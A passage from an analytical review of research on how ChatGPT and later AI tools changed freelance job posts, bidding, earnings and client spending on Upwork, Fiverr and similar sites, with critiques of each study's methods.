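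Liu and his coauthors argue that freelancers kept bidding because ChatGPT made each job quicker to do, so even a smaller chance of winning was worth the effort, and because it let them try new kinds of work. Demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, but bids on programming jobs fell much less. Existing freelancers shifted their bids towards programming, especially those who already had top ratings or good earnings. New arrivals don't explain the difference, because programming did not attract significantly more of them.

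This shift into programming could itself be a sign of what AI can do, because ChatGPT apparently helped some freelancers sell code when they could not before. Exposed freelancers who made the shift earned about 12% more per bid, so at least some clients accepted their work. But these freelancers were unusually successful to begin with, and some may already have known how to program.

The shift also makes bids per post a poor measure of demand. Bids per post rose by about 22% in programming and 9% in other exposed work, even though the fall in posts was about the same in both. Someone judging demand by the number of bidders would have wrongly concluded that it fell fastest in programming.

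Liu and colleagues tried other cutoffs for exposure, other statistical models and an imaginary release date one year earlier, none of which changed the conclusion. They also found that, without a comparison group, posts in the exposed submarkets dropped by about 10% when ChatGPT was released and then by about another 5% each month. The monthly decline could reflect clients slowly discovering ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, or both.

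### Comparing the estimates

The intervals below come from each study's standard errors.

| Study | Period | Exposed work | Comparison | Change in posts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Jul 2021–Jul 2023 | Writing, software, engineering | Data entry, audio, video | −21% | −33% to −7% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Jul 2021–Jul 2023 | Graphic design, 3D modeling | Data entry, audio, video | −17% | −25% to −9% |
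| Teutloff and colleagues | Jan 2021–Sep 2023 | 12 clusters, mostly writing and translation | 45 clusters, including graphic design | −24% | −37% to −10% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sep 2021–Aug 2023 | 917 submarkets | 165 submarkets | −20% | −25% to −15% |

The three estimates for ChatGPT are close partly by coincidence, because they are averages over very different sets of jobs. The exposed group is about 10% of the clusters in Teutloff's study and 85% of the submarkets in Liu's. If ChatGPT had the same effect everywhere, demand for the narrower group of highly exposed jobs should have fallen much further than demand for the broad one.

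Demirci's and Liu's teams may well have studied the same site, so the three studies can't be counted as three independent confirmations. The sites in those two studies had almost the same number of distinct skill tags, 2,712 and 2,719, over nearly the same period. Teutloff's site was probably a different one, because most types of work there were growing, while posts in Demirci's sample fell in every group.

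The results for programming conflict. Demirci's team found a 21% fall in software job posts, and Liu's figures imply a fall of about 18% for exposed programming work. Teutloff's team put most programming in the complementary group, where average demand barely changed, although posts involving JavaScript, HTML and CSS did worse than other programming posts. Qiao and colleagues found that web developers got more jobs. Differences in the comparison groups could explain much of this conflict, since Demirci's estimate for software shrinks to about 5% when data entry is the only comparison. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance programmers in 2023.

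The results for images also conflict. Liu's team analyzed image-related work separately, in two ways, and found no significant effect. If the two teams used the same site, the difference must come from their methods. The nearly constant ratio of image posts to manual-intensive posts suggests that the null result is closer to the truth, at least for the number of posts across the whole site.

The evidence on writing is much more consistent. Demand for writing work fell on both sites, under every method and relative to every comparison group. The drop was roughly 20% to 30% for large categories and more than half for a few narrow ones.

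All three teams also weight small and large categories equally, so their estimates describe the fall in an average category, not the share of all exposed posts that disappeared. This matters because the largest falls were not in the largest categories. In Teutloff's study, demand for blog content, the biggest affected cluster, fell by 20%, a third as much as demand for "about us" pages.

### How finely can job posts describe tasks?

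Narrow categories of job posts are better for identifying which tasks AI can do, but each contains few posts, so the counts vary a lot by chance.

The typical submarket in Liu's study had only about 20 posts a month. Chance alone would move that count by four or five posts, or about 22%, which is as large as the estimated effect of ChatGPT. With more than a thousand submarkets, the team could estimate the average effect precisely but could say very little about any one submarket. In Teutloff's study, the median substitutable cluster had 166 posts a week, or roughly 700 a month. Chance would move that count by about 4%, so a 20% fall would stand out. On sites of this size, around a hundred categories may be close to the most that can be tracked individually from month to month.

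More data would reduce chance variation, but skill tags still wouldn't describe the tasks. The tag "content writing" could refer to a 300-word blog post or a long technical report, and it doesn't show how good the writing has to be. On the site that Teutloff's team studied, the software also suggests tags based on the post's title. Clients can edit them but have little reason to be careful.

Sites also rename their tags. "News writing style" appeared in 2021 and 2022 but not in 2023, while "news writing" appeared only from 2022 onwards. Counting individual tags would suggest that one type of writing had disappeared and another had grown, when only the label had changed. Teutloff's team therefore grouped tags by meaning and merged unstable clusters, which is another reason they ended up with 116 clusters instead of the original 286.

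Chin and colleagues got closer to measuring individual tasks by using a language model to identify the activities involved in each service on Upwork. They combined the resulting 3,000-plus descriptions into over 400 standardized tasks. But a typical Upwork post asks for about 3.2 of these tasks, so when a client stops posting, researchers still can't tell which tasks AI took over. For example, a client who wants someone to research, write and upload a weekly article might stop hiring because AI can write it, but might also keep hiring because AI can't upload it.

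Their task-level results also cover only AI-related posts, which are better evidence of new work than of work that AI has replaced. Between 2023 and 2025, building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% to 17.8% of the tasks in these posts. AI-generated writing also lost share, while video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation gained. On average, 8.4% of task pairs in AI-related posts were combinations that clients had rarely or never requested before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. A category defined in 2022 may therefore no longer describe the jobs that clients post now.

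### What has happened since 2023?

The data in all three main studies end by September 2023, although two were published in journals in 2025 and the third was revised in 2026. The studies measure the effects of the original ChatGPT, the image generators of 2022 and, for the last few months, GPT-4. These systems are now badly out of date, so the studies can't show what current AI can do.

The best newer evidence on freelance posts is the Upwork data in Chin's study, which run to the first half of 2026. The data are shares of all posts, with no comparison group, so they can show which types of work fell as a share of posts but not why. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts on Upwork overall. Over the next year, content writing's share of posts fell by almost another third.

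| Type of work on Upwork | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Scripts and utilities | 1.34% | 0.99% | −26% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
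| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Demand for freelance writing was still falling more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Demand for graphic design hardly changed, although image generators had improved greatly by then. Clients may still want a designer to choose and revise the pictures, or designers may now use the generators themselves. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

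The table also shows why researchers can't simply rerun the 2023 studies on new data. Demirci's comparison group included both data entry and video as work that ChatGPT supposedly couldn't do. Data entry is now shrinking quickly while video grows, so the result of an update would depend on how much weight each received. Current language models can also often do data entry, so it can't serve as an unaffected category.

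Second-hand reports are consistent with the decline in Chin's data, though they deserve less weight than the published studies. Mediabistro's *Go Freelance* cites a count of 2.2 million Upwork projects by the company Vollna, in which writing projects fell by 32% in 2025 and 11 of 12 categories declined. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, apparently describing the same count, reports a fall of about 9% for the whole site. If both figures come from the same count, writing fell by around 25% relative to the site as a whole. But if nearly every category is falling, it is harder to find one that shows what would have happened without AI.

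*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses 34.8 million ordinary US job advertisements from public companies to test whether AI agents, a newer kind of AI that carries out tasks over many steps, affected hiring. It infers each company's exposure to agents from how its share price moved with their weekly use. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent from Anthropic, the six-month difference was 4.7%. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for agents.

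This suggests that the newer systems are affecting demand in ways the 2023 studies could not have detected. But the exposure measure depends on what investors believed about each company and doesn't identify tasks. The equivalent test for freelance work would compare posts for narrow types of work before and after the release of a capable agent, using labels researchers had fixed in advance.

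## What happened to freelance prices and earnings?

If AI halves the time a job takes, clients may keep posting the job but pay less for it, so prices could reflect AI progress that the number of job posts does not. However, the most obvious measure, the average price of a job, is a very poor guide to that progress.

Suppose clients buy 60 simple jobs at $50 each and 40 complex jobs at $300 each. They spend $15,000, or an average of $150 per job. If AI then takes over 30 of the simple jobs, clients spend $13,500 on the remaining 70, or about $193 per job. The average rises by 29% even though no prices changed, which is purely a composition effect. The median is distorted even more, rising from $50 to $300, because most of the remaining jobs are complex.

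Upwork's current business may be an example. Upwork told investors that in the third quarter of 2026 its platform continued a "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work and larger clients". That shift would raise the average contract value even if no freelancer raised their prices.

### Rates, budgets, prices and earnings

Other measures of pay are misleading in different ways. Suppose the freelancers in the example all charge $25 an hour, so a simple job takes two hours and a complex one takes twelve. One AI replaces freelancers on 30 simple jobs. Another lets them do every simple job in half the time, and we assume that competition then halves the price of a simple job to $25 and that clients don't order any more of them.

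| Measure | AI replaces 30 simple jobs | AI halves the time for simple jobs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | −30% | No change | −30% |
| Hourly rate | No change | No change | No change |
| Average price per job | +29% | −10% | +21% |
| Price of a simple job | No change | −50% | −50% |
| Total earnings | −10% | −10% | −15% |

Total earnings fall by 10% whether AI replaces freelancers or speeds them up, and the hourly rate never changes. In the last column, the average price rises by 21%, although the only price that changed fell by half. To distinguish the cases, we need the number of jobs and the price of the same kind of job over time.

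Freelancers in Bangladesh described something like the middle case in interviews. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* concludes that when freelancers and clients have the same AI tools, "the faster time becomes the basis for the price".

The budgets that clients state in job posts reflect both the price of the work and the size of the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI*, a study of cover letters on Freelancer.com by Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), uses a post's minimum budget to measure job size. Upwork data support this choice. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for other posts of the same type and month, but posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. AI-related jobs on hourly contracts also took 41% more hours, which combined with the higher rates implies about 43% more money per job. Most of the difference in budgets therefore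 probably reflects bigger projects.

### Did exposed freelancers earn less?

The best-known estimates of earnings come from *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), which used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers, editors and proofreaders got 2.0% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the comparison group. They were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to get any job in a given month.

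Much of the gap between the 2% and the 20% to 24% falls in job posts comes from how the 2% was calculated. In a typical month, only 18% of the freelancers in the sample started a job. Hui and colleagues handled the zeros with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but equals zero at zero. When most of the values are zero, its results can't be read as percentages.

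For example, if 18 of 100 freelancers have one job each and the other 82 have none, losing two jobs to ChatGPT reduces the number of jobs by 11%. The inverse hyperbolic sine of 0 is 0 and that of 1 is about 0.88, so the average of the transformed job counts falls by 2 × 0.88/100, or about 0.018. Someone who reads this as a percentage will report a fall of 1.8%.

The team also reports a Poisson regression in an appendix, which handles zeros without transforming them. Its coefficient of −0.154 corresponds to a 14% fall in jobs, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 24%. This is a better estimate of how much work exposed freelancers lost, and it is much closer to the estimates from studies of job posts.

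The 5.2% fall in earnings has the same problem, and measuring earnings in cents instead of dollars would have made it about 10%. Other versions of the analysis gave falls ranging from 3.5% (not statistically significant) to 9.5%.

Pay per job hardly changed among freelancers who found work in a given month. The number of jobs fell by 4.7% and earnings by 5.1%, although the earnings estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of several percent in pay per job. The overall declines of 2% in jobs and 5% in earnings don't show that pay per job fell by about 3%, because the transformed earnings figure drops sharply when a freelancer earns nothing. Going from $100 in a month to nothing lowers it by 5.3. Multiplying this by the 1.2-point drop in the chance of having work gives about 6%, which is more than the whole reported fall in earnings.

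Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the team's summary for general readers, adds that the declines were still growing when the data ended. The data can't show whether clients offered less work or freelancers chose to take less. The data also exclude anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

Hui and colleagues found almost the same effects for image generators. Freelancers in design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in unaffected occupations. The image result is much less robust, though the team finds the match reassuring. The Poisson estimate is a 5% fall in jobs, with an interval that includes both a halving and a large increase. The team also treated the whole period after April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, as affected, although the image generators didn't open to the public until that summer and autumn. As with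 the job posts, the evidence that image generators reduced freelance work in 2022 is weak.

### Did the best freelancers lose most?

Hui and colleagues also found signs that successful freelancers did worse than others. Among writers and editors without Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, jobs fell by 1.7% and earnings by about 5%, compared with about 4% and 13% for those with the badge. Freelancers with higher past earnings, hourly rates or success rates also lost more jobs. The pattern was less consistent in image work, where the badge made no significant difference.

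Top freelancers charged more per job and did not significantly cut their prices after the new tools arrived. The team suggests this may be why top freelancers lost more, since a cheap substitute appeals most to clients who are paying a lot. Another possibility is that AI helped weaker freelancers catch up.

But the comparison partly reflects how often freelancers worked to begin with. If everyone lost 10% of their jobs, someone who used to have a job in 40 months out of 100 would lose four of those months, while someone who had a job in 10 months out of 100 would lose one. The team's method would record a loss four times as large for the busier freelancer. The results show that a good record gave no obvious protection, but they don't establish that top freelancers lost a larger share of their work.

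### Do clients still pay for skill?

If a novice with ChatGPT writes as well as an experienced copywriter, clients have less reason to pay for experience. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization. Commoditization would be useful evidence about AI capability because it could appear even if AI replaced nobody and the number of jobs stayed the same. It is also plausible, since several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers improve their work more than it helps stronger ones.

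To look for it, Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022. They counted the contracts each person won in every quarter from the start of 2021 to March 2026, and measured how well four kinds of information on a profile predicted those numbers:

- *Self-presentation* is the freelancer's title, description, skill tags and location.
- *Credentials* are education, past employment and portfolio.
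- *Reputation* is ratings, written feedback, badges and previous contracts.
- *Price* is the posted hourly rate.

Siddiq and Zhang used a small language model to turn each piece of text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that they could use in a regression. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which skills or degrees matter. They then fitted a linear model for each quarter to predict every freelancer's contracts from the embeddings, ratings and hourly rates. The model explained about a third of the variation in contracts.

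They divided each prediction among the four kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one freelancer, a model that uses only reputation predicts 5, a model that uses only price predicts 3, and a model that uses both predicts 5.5. Reputation adds 3 contracts if we include it before price and 2.5 if we include it after, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.75. Price adds 1 if we include it first and 0.5 if we include it second, so its Shapley value is 0.75. The two values sum to 3.5, the difference between the 5.5 contracts predicted using both and the average of 2.

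Siddiq and Zhang used difference-in-differences to see how these values changed after ChatGPT. In the most exposed categories, which are all types of translation, the combined value of self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work. The value of price rose by 1.1%. The changes were larger in the last four quarters of the data, at −10.1% and +1.8%.

### Why the 7.8% is hard to interpret

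A Shapley value measures how far a piece of information raises or lowers a freelancer's predicted number of contracts, not how much clients care about that information. But Siddiq and Zhang describe these changes as clients caring less about skill and more about price.

When demand for translation falls, a profile with "translator" in its title predicts fewer contracts, so the value of self-presentation falls for translators even if the clients who still hire them read profiles as before. The main model also covers all types of work together, so it gives a degree or a good rating the same weight for a translator as for a photographer. It therefore can't directly show that translators' clients changed their minds about skill. A more flexible model gave similar results, but its Shapley values have the same ambiguity.

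Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge part of this problem. They estimate that demand in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0%, and the four values sum to predicted demand, so the values had to fall overall. They argue that the informative result is the rise in price, which went against the general decline.

The rise in the value of price is ambiguous too. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates won more contracts, but this advantage later shrank across the whole site. If freelancers in exposed categories charge less than average, their low rates now count against them less in the model than before. The value of price would then rise for them even though price had become a worse predictor of who gets work.

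### Did work move to cheaper freelancers?

In a more direct test, Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into a stronger and a weaker half by how much their profiles had raised their predicted demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters. When they split freelancers by hourly rate instead, the more expensive half's lead shrank by 3.2%, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 7.9% in the last four quarters.

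UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes the last figure as a 7.9% increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers. The gap can narrow because expensive freelancers lose work, even if cheaper ones gain none.

The gap can narrow even when everyone loses the same share of their work. Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. If a strong freelancer's contracts fall from ten a quarter to eight, and a weak one who used to win one contract every quarter now wins one in four quarters out of five, both have lost 20%. But the strong freelancer's measure falls by about 0.20 and the weak one's by about 0.14 on average, so the gap narrows by 0.06. Siddiq and Zhang's estimate, which they report as 6.2%, is a narrowing of 0.064. The numbers in this example are invented, so the close match is luck,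 but the example shows that the gap can narrow this much without clients valuing skill any less.

The same arithmetic suggests that demand fell by more than the estimated 7.0%. Freelancers won no contracts in 52% of the quarters in the data, and someone with no contracts can't lose any. If exposed freelancers were about as busy as the rest, a 7% fall on this measure would mean they lost roughly a fifth of their contracts.

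Siddiq and Zhang checked their results by shuffling the exposure scores among the 102 types of work 2,000 times. About 35% of the shuffles narrowed or widened the gap between strong and weak freelancers by at least as much as the real scores did, and 41% did so for the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers. In the last four quarters, the figures were 17% and 12%, which is still not strong evidence for either result alone. But only 0.5% of the shuffles narrowed both gaps by at least as much as the real scores did in those quarters, so the combined result is harder to dismiss as chance.

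### What a single snapshot can miss

Siddiq and Zhang reconstructed freelancers' reputations for each quarter, but they took all their other information about freelancers from March 2026 profiles. They therefore use a description that a freelancer rewrote in 2025 to help predict that freelancer's contracts in 2021. Degrees and past jobs change slowly, so the error is probably smaller for credentials than for self-presentation.

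Posted rates are also from March 2026. To check whether this matters, Siddiq and Zhang looked at what clients had paid on hourly contracts. An individual freelancer's rate typically varied by about $8 an hour over the period, while posted rates varied by about $46 between freelancers. Freelancers with high rates in 2026 had therefore usually charged high rates in 2021. This stability also made hourly rates a poor indicator of AI's effects, at least among freelancers who stayed.

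The missing freelancers are harder to deal with, because the study leaves out both closed accounts and anyone who started after 2022. If clients switched from established translators to newcomers, the study would record this as a fall in demand for translation.

The exposure scores may also make AI's effect look too small, especially in the later results. Like music production, graphic design and back-end software development are doubtful comparisons. They score 0 and 0.05, so both count as almost unaffected by AI even in 2026.

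Even if clients do rely less on profiles, the reason may be that AI has made freelancers' profiles more alike, rather than their work. According to Siddiq and Zhang, Cui and coauthors found that an AI writing tool led freelancers to tailor their cover letters more closely to each job, while tailoring became a weaker predictor of a reply. That is evidence that AI can write a convincing cover letter, not that it can do the job. Siddiq and Zhang reply that credentials also lost value, and degrees are harder to fake than a good description. But the credentials measure also includes accounts of past jobs and portfolio projects that freelancers write themselves.

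### How freelancers changed their bidding

Freelancers' choices can also change what they earn. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) compares how established freelancers on a large site bid for jobs before and after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers moved into other types of work or left the site when demand fell. They were less likely to leave when more competitors arrived, and bid on lower-value jobs instead.

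Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives more detail on an early version of the study, which covered 312,143 freelancers. Established freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer bids after ChatGPT came out, and their bids shifted away from jobs worth more than $1,000. But total contracts and earnings on the site held steady. Much of the fall in bids may therefore be ordinary turnover, because people selected for being active before a certain date tend to be less active afterwards. Liu and colleagues counted everyone's bids, used a comparison group, and found a fall of only 15%.

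The final version, published in 2026 as *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, has a different emphasis. It reports that freelancers more exposed to AI moved their bids towards higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to do this, cut back their bidding, or switch to other types of work, perhaps because their skills were hard to use elsewhere.

The earlier version examined how freelancers responded to falling demand and new competitors, while the final version compared people with more and less exposure to AI, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the first suggests that freelancers move down the market, and the second suggests that they move up. Because the direction evidently depends on the comparison, neither result is strong evidence of what AI can do.

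Average prices and earnings can mislead when freelancers change the kind of work they take. If writers stop bidding on $50 blog posts and win a few $1,000 projects instead, their average contract gets larger even though no client is paying more for the same work. Similarly, someone who switches from writing product descriptions to selling code may earn as much as before, even if AI has completely taken over product descriptions.

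### Which signal is most informative?

The number of jobs in a narrow category is the most useful of these signals for judging what AI can do. If AI alone caused that number to fall, the percentage fall is the minimum share of jobs that AI did acceptably. A fall in price doesn't establish such a minimum, because prices can also fall when more freelancers compete for the same work, whether or not AI can do it well.

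Prices would be most useful as an indicator where AI speeds freelancers up without changing the number of jobs. None of these studies tracked the price of the same kind of job over several years, which is needed to see this effect. Hui and colleagues measured earnings, Siddiq and Zhang used posted rates from a single date, and Chin and colleagues compared different kinds of job.

How much clients value skill could in principle be more informative than the other two measures, because it should fall as AI closes the gap between weak and strong freelancers, but at present it is the least reliable of the three. A better test would cover a single type of work, such as Spanish translation, and measure whether clients choosing among bidders for the same job had become less willing to pay extra for the one with the best record.

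## Is client spending moving from freelancers to AI?

When job posts fall, clients may have paid for AI instead, given the work to an employee, or decided they didn't need it done. Payment records are more informative than job posts because they include both a company's freelance bills and its AI bills.

Stevens used Ramp records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He counted card and bank payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The study covers only companies that paid a marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

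The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the two AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the second quarter of 2025.

Most of the increase in AI spending can't have come from freelancer budgets. Freelance marketplaces' share of spending fell by 0.52 percentage points while AI providers' share rose by 2.85, so the loss could account for at most 18% of the gain. The rest presumably paid for other things, such as tools for employees or the models inside software companies' own products.

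The fall in the marketplaces' share also exaggerates the fall in freelance spending, because a share shrinks when a company's other spending grows. Stevens therefore checked total marketplace spending and found that it had indeed been shrinking since the third quarter of 2024, but the decline apparently began more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

The number of companies that stopped using freelancers is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have stopped anyway. Every company in the sample was using freelancers in early 2022, and the study leaves out companies that started later. If 21% of clients stopped each year for ordinary reasons, such as finishing a website, about half would have stopped after three years. According to Ramp's summary, more than half "have stopped entirely", but the study looked at a single quarter, and a company that hires a freelancer twice a year could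 easily pay nothing in that quarter.

### Where the three cents come from

The study's best-known result is that the companies most exposed to AI spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers. Stevens sorted companies into four exposure groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, then used difference-in-differences to estimate how much each group's freelance and AI shares had changed by the third quarter of 2025, relative to the least exposed group. The $0.03 is the most exposed group's rise in AI share divided by its fall in freelance share.

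| Group | Freelance share | AI share | Reported AI spending per $1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | −15 points | +0.8 points | $0.03 |
| Second most exposed | −2 points | About +0.6 points (implied) | $0.30 |

The figures in the first row are slightly inconsistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, not $0.03. Stevens also describes the result as a 20-fold to 25-fold cost saving, which would mean $0.04 to $0.05 of AI spending per dollar.

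It is also unclear which companies are in the top group. Stevens calls it a quartile, which would normally mean the quarter of companies with the highest freelance shares, but also defines it as companies that do at least 75% of their spending through marketplaces. A company that fits the second definition probably pays most of its other bills outside Ramp. If it later moved those bills to Ramp, it would appear to be moving away from freelancers.

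### Substitution or two separate trends?

A company whose budget is growing can appear in these results to replace freelancers with AI even if it hasn't cut its freelance spending. Suppose it spends $20,000 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers and nothing on AI. Three years later its budget has doubled, and it spends $20,000 on freelancers and $1,000 on AI. Its freelance share has fallen by 10 percentage points and its AI share has risen by half a point, which gives a ratio of $0.05 of AI spending for every "lost" freelance dollar.

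Comparing groups doesn't solve this problem, because Stevens measures changes in percentage points. If every company's budget doubled while its freelance spending stayed the same, a company with a 20% freelance share would lose 10 points, while one with a 0.2% share would lose only 0.1. The same would happen if a weak economy made all companies halve their freelance spending. In both cases, the companies that had relied most on freelancers would show by far the largest fall, even if AI had no effect.

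The choice of groups also biases the results through regression to the mean. A company that happened to commission a big website in spring 2022 would land in the top group, and its freelance share would fall once the website was finished. This makes the top group's 15-point fall too large and the estimate of AI spending per dollar of lost freelance spending too small.

The timing also casts doubt on ChatGPT as the only cause. Stevens dates ChatGPT's introduction to October 2022 and counts effects from the third quarter of that year, but OpenAI released it on November 30. Stevens reports significant results for the most exposed group in every period, which, taken literally, includes a quarter that ended two months before the release. This group had also spent significantly more on freelancers at the end of 2021 than in early 2022, so its spending may already have been declining. Stevens acknowledges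 this earlier fall but points out that the later one was much larger and lasted.

The two rows of the table give us reason to doubt the ratio. AI spending rose by about the same amount in both groups, even though freelance spending fell more than seven times as much in one as in the other. We would expect this if AI spending and freelance spending were changing for separate reasons. It could also happen if AI costs were mostly fixed, so that one subscription could replace either a little freelance work or a lot.

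The best evidence for substitution is that companies that had relied more on freelancers started paying for AI earlier and devoted a larger share of their spending to it. But young technology companies may be keen on both outsourcing and new software, which would produce the same pattern even if AI replaced no freelancers.

A better test would check whether each company's freelance spending fell after it first paid for AI, relative to similar companies that had not yet done so. This would connect the two trends within companies, which the comparison of groups does not do, but it would not be conclusive because companies choose when to start paying for AI.

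Clients are probably moving some spending from freelancers to AI. The strongest evidence is that the studies of job posts found a consistent fall in demand for writing. But the $0.03 figure is not a reliable estimate of how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work.

### Three cents is not the cost of doing the work

Even if AI caused the whole fall in freelance spending, replacing a freelancer would cost more than the measured AI spending. Stevens leaves out AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta because Ramp's records don't separate it from those companies' other products. The study also has no data on what companies spend on engineers and computing to run AI themselves.

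The largest cost missing from the $0.03 figure is probably employees' time. On the GDPval tasks, reviewing an AI's attempt cost about 24% as much as a professional's work, so even if the AI were free and always succeeded, review would cost about $0.24 for each dollar of professional work it replaced. Ramp's summary nevertheless presents the $0.03 as "roughly 25x cost savings".

Some of the lost freelance spending may also have paid for work that companies now give to employees or no longer want. Payment records don't include the type of work. A payment to Upwork could be for a logo, a translation or a month of bookkeeping, so even a perfect estimate of substitution would not show which of these tasks AI can do.

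### Upwork and Fiverr in 2026

Spending on Upwork as a whole was still growing when Stevens's data ended. Clients spent about $1.02 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 2% more than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). New clients and bigger projects had apparently made up for clients who left. Stevens's sample includes the clients who left but not the new ones, so it makes the market look worse than it was.

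Client spending across all of Upwork began to fall in 2026. Upwork (2026) reported that second-quarter GSV was 3.6% lower than a year earlier, and its half-year totals imply almost no change in the first quarter. Third-quarter GSV, which Upwork (2026) reported as $914 million, was about 10% lower than a year earlier. Revenue fell by only 8% because Upwork kept a slightly larger share of each dollar that clients spent. Upwork expected revenue to fall by nearly 13% in the fourth quarter, according to StockStory's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026).

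Fiverr is declining faster. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that revenue from Fiverr's marketplace fell by 24.7% in the third quarter. Total revenue fell by only 15.8%, partly because a promotion for AutoDS, Fiverr's software for online shops, did well. The marketplace figure is the better guide to demand for freelancers.

Both companies also count the clients who bought something over the previous 12 months, and report how much each spent on average. Multiplying the two gives the change in total annual spending:

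| Site and date | Active clients | Change in a year | Annual spending per client | Change in a year | Implied change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork, June 2026 | 763,000 | −4% | $5,230 | +5% | About 0 |
| Upwork, September 2026 | About 717,000 | −10% | $5,418 | +8% | −3% |
| Fiverr, June 2026 | 2.7 million | −22% | $368 | +16% | −10% |
| Fiverr, September 2026 | 2.4 million | −26% | $373 | +13% | −16% |

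The 717,000 is an estimate, calculated by dividing Upwork's GSV over the previous 12 months by its GSV per client. The annual figures also respond slowly, because a client who last used Fiverr in June 2026 remains an "active buyer" until June 2027. The fall of about 25% in marketplace revenue in the latest quarter is therefore a better indication of current demand than the 16% in the table.

Upwork describes its spending per client as a record, but the average could have risen because low-spending clients left. A year earlier, Upwork (2025) had 794,000 active clients, who spent an average of $5,036. If the roughly 77,000 clients it has since lost each spent about $1,500 a year, their departure alone would raise the average to $5,418. Some clients are probably spending more, though, since the number of contracts worth at least $100,000 rose by 7%.

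The same pattern appeared at Fiverr before its total spending fell much. In the third quarter of 2025, its number of buyers was down 11.7% and spending per buyer was up 11.7%, according to TipRanks (2025), so the two changes nearly canceled out. By 2026, too many buyers had left for higher spending per buyer to make up the difference.

### From company totals to particular tasks

We can't tell from a company's total which tasks AI has learned to do. Suppose a site handles $100 million of writing and $900 million of other work. If AI takes over 60% of the writing and nothing else changes, the total falls by 6%. A weak economy that reduced spending on everything by 6% would give the same total.

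Totals are especially uninformative about small categories. Chin and colleagues found that content writing made up 1.3% of Upwork posts in early 2026, so total posts would fall by only that much if AI took over every content writing job. Losses in content writing are also too small to explain most of the 10% fall in Upwork's GSV.

Fiverr's chief financial officer, Esti Levy-Dadon, told investors that writing and translation had fallen by more than 24% over the year to June, the steepest decline of any category (*Q2 2026 Fiverr International Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). If she meant spending, the category fell by about 16% relative to the whole site, where total spending fell by about 10%. The decline is consistent with AI taking over this work, but the figure doesn't separate writing from translation, or blog posts from legal contracts.

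Even a narrow category like graphic design can contain opposite trends. CTech (2026) lists simple graphic design, entry-level programming and basic copywriting among the work that Fiverr is losing to AI. Yet graphics and programming are also the fastest-growing categories for projects worth $1,000 or more, growing over 25% in the year to June. Total spending on graphic design could hide both changes.

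Large projects' share of the value of completed projects on Fiverr rose from 15% to 16% between June and September. But total annual spending fell by roughly 10% between those dates, so the amount spent on large projects may not have grown. Annual growth in large graphics and programming projects slowed to the mid-teens in the third quarter.

Upwork's total similarly combines growth in one group with decline in another. GSV from what it calls AI-skilled talent rose by 55% to $112 million in the third quarter, or about 12% of the total. This implies that GSV from everyone else fell by about 15%. But freelancers can move between the groups. A web developer who adds AI skills to a profile might then count as AI-skilled, and the same work for the same clients would appear as growth in one group and decline in the other.

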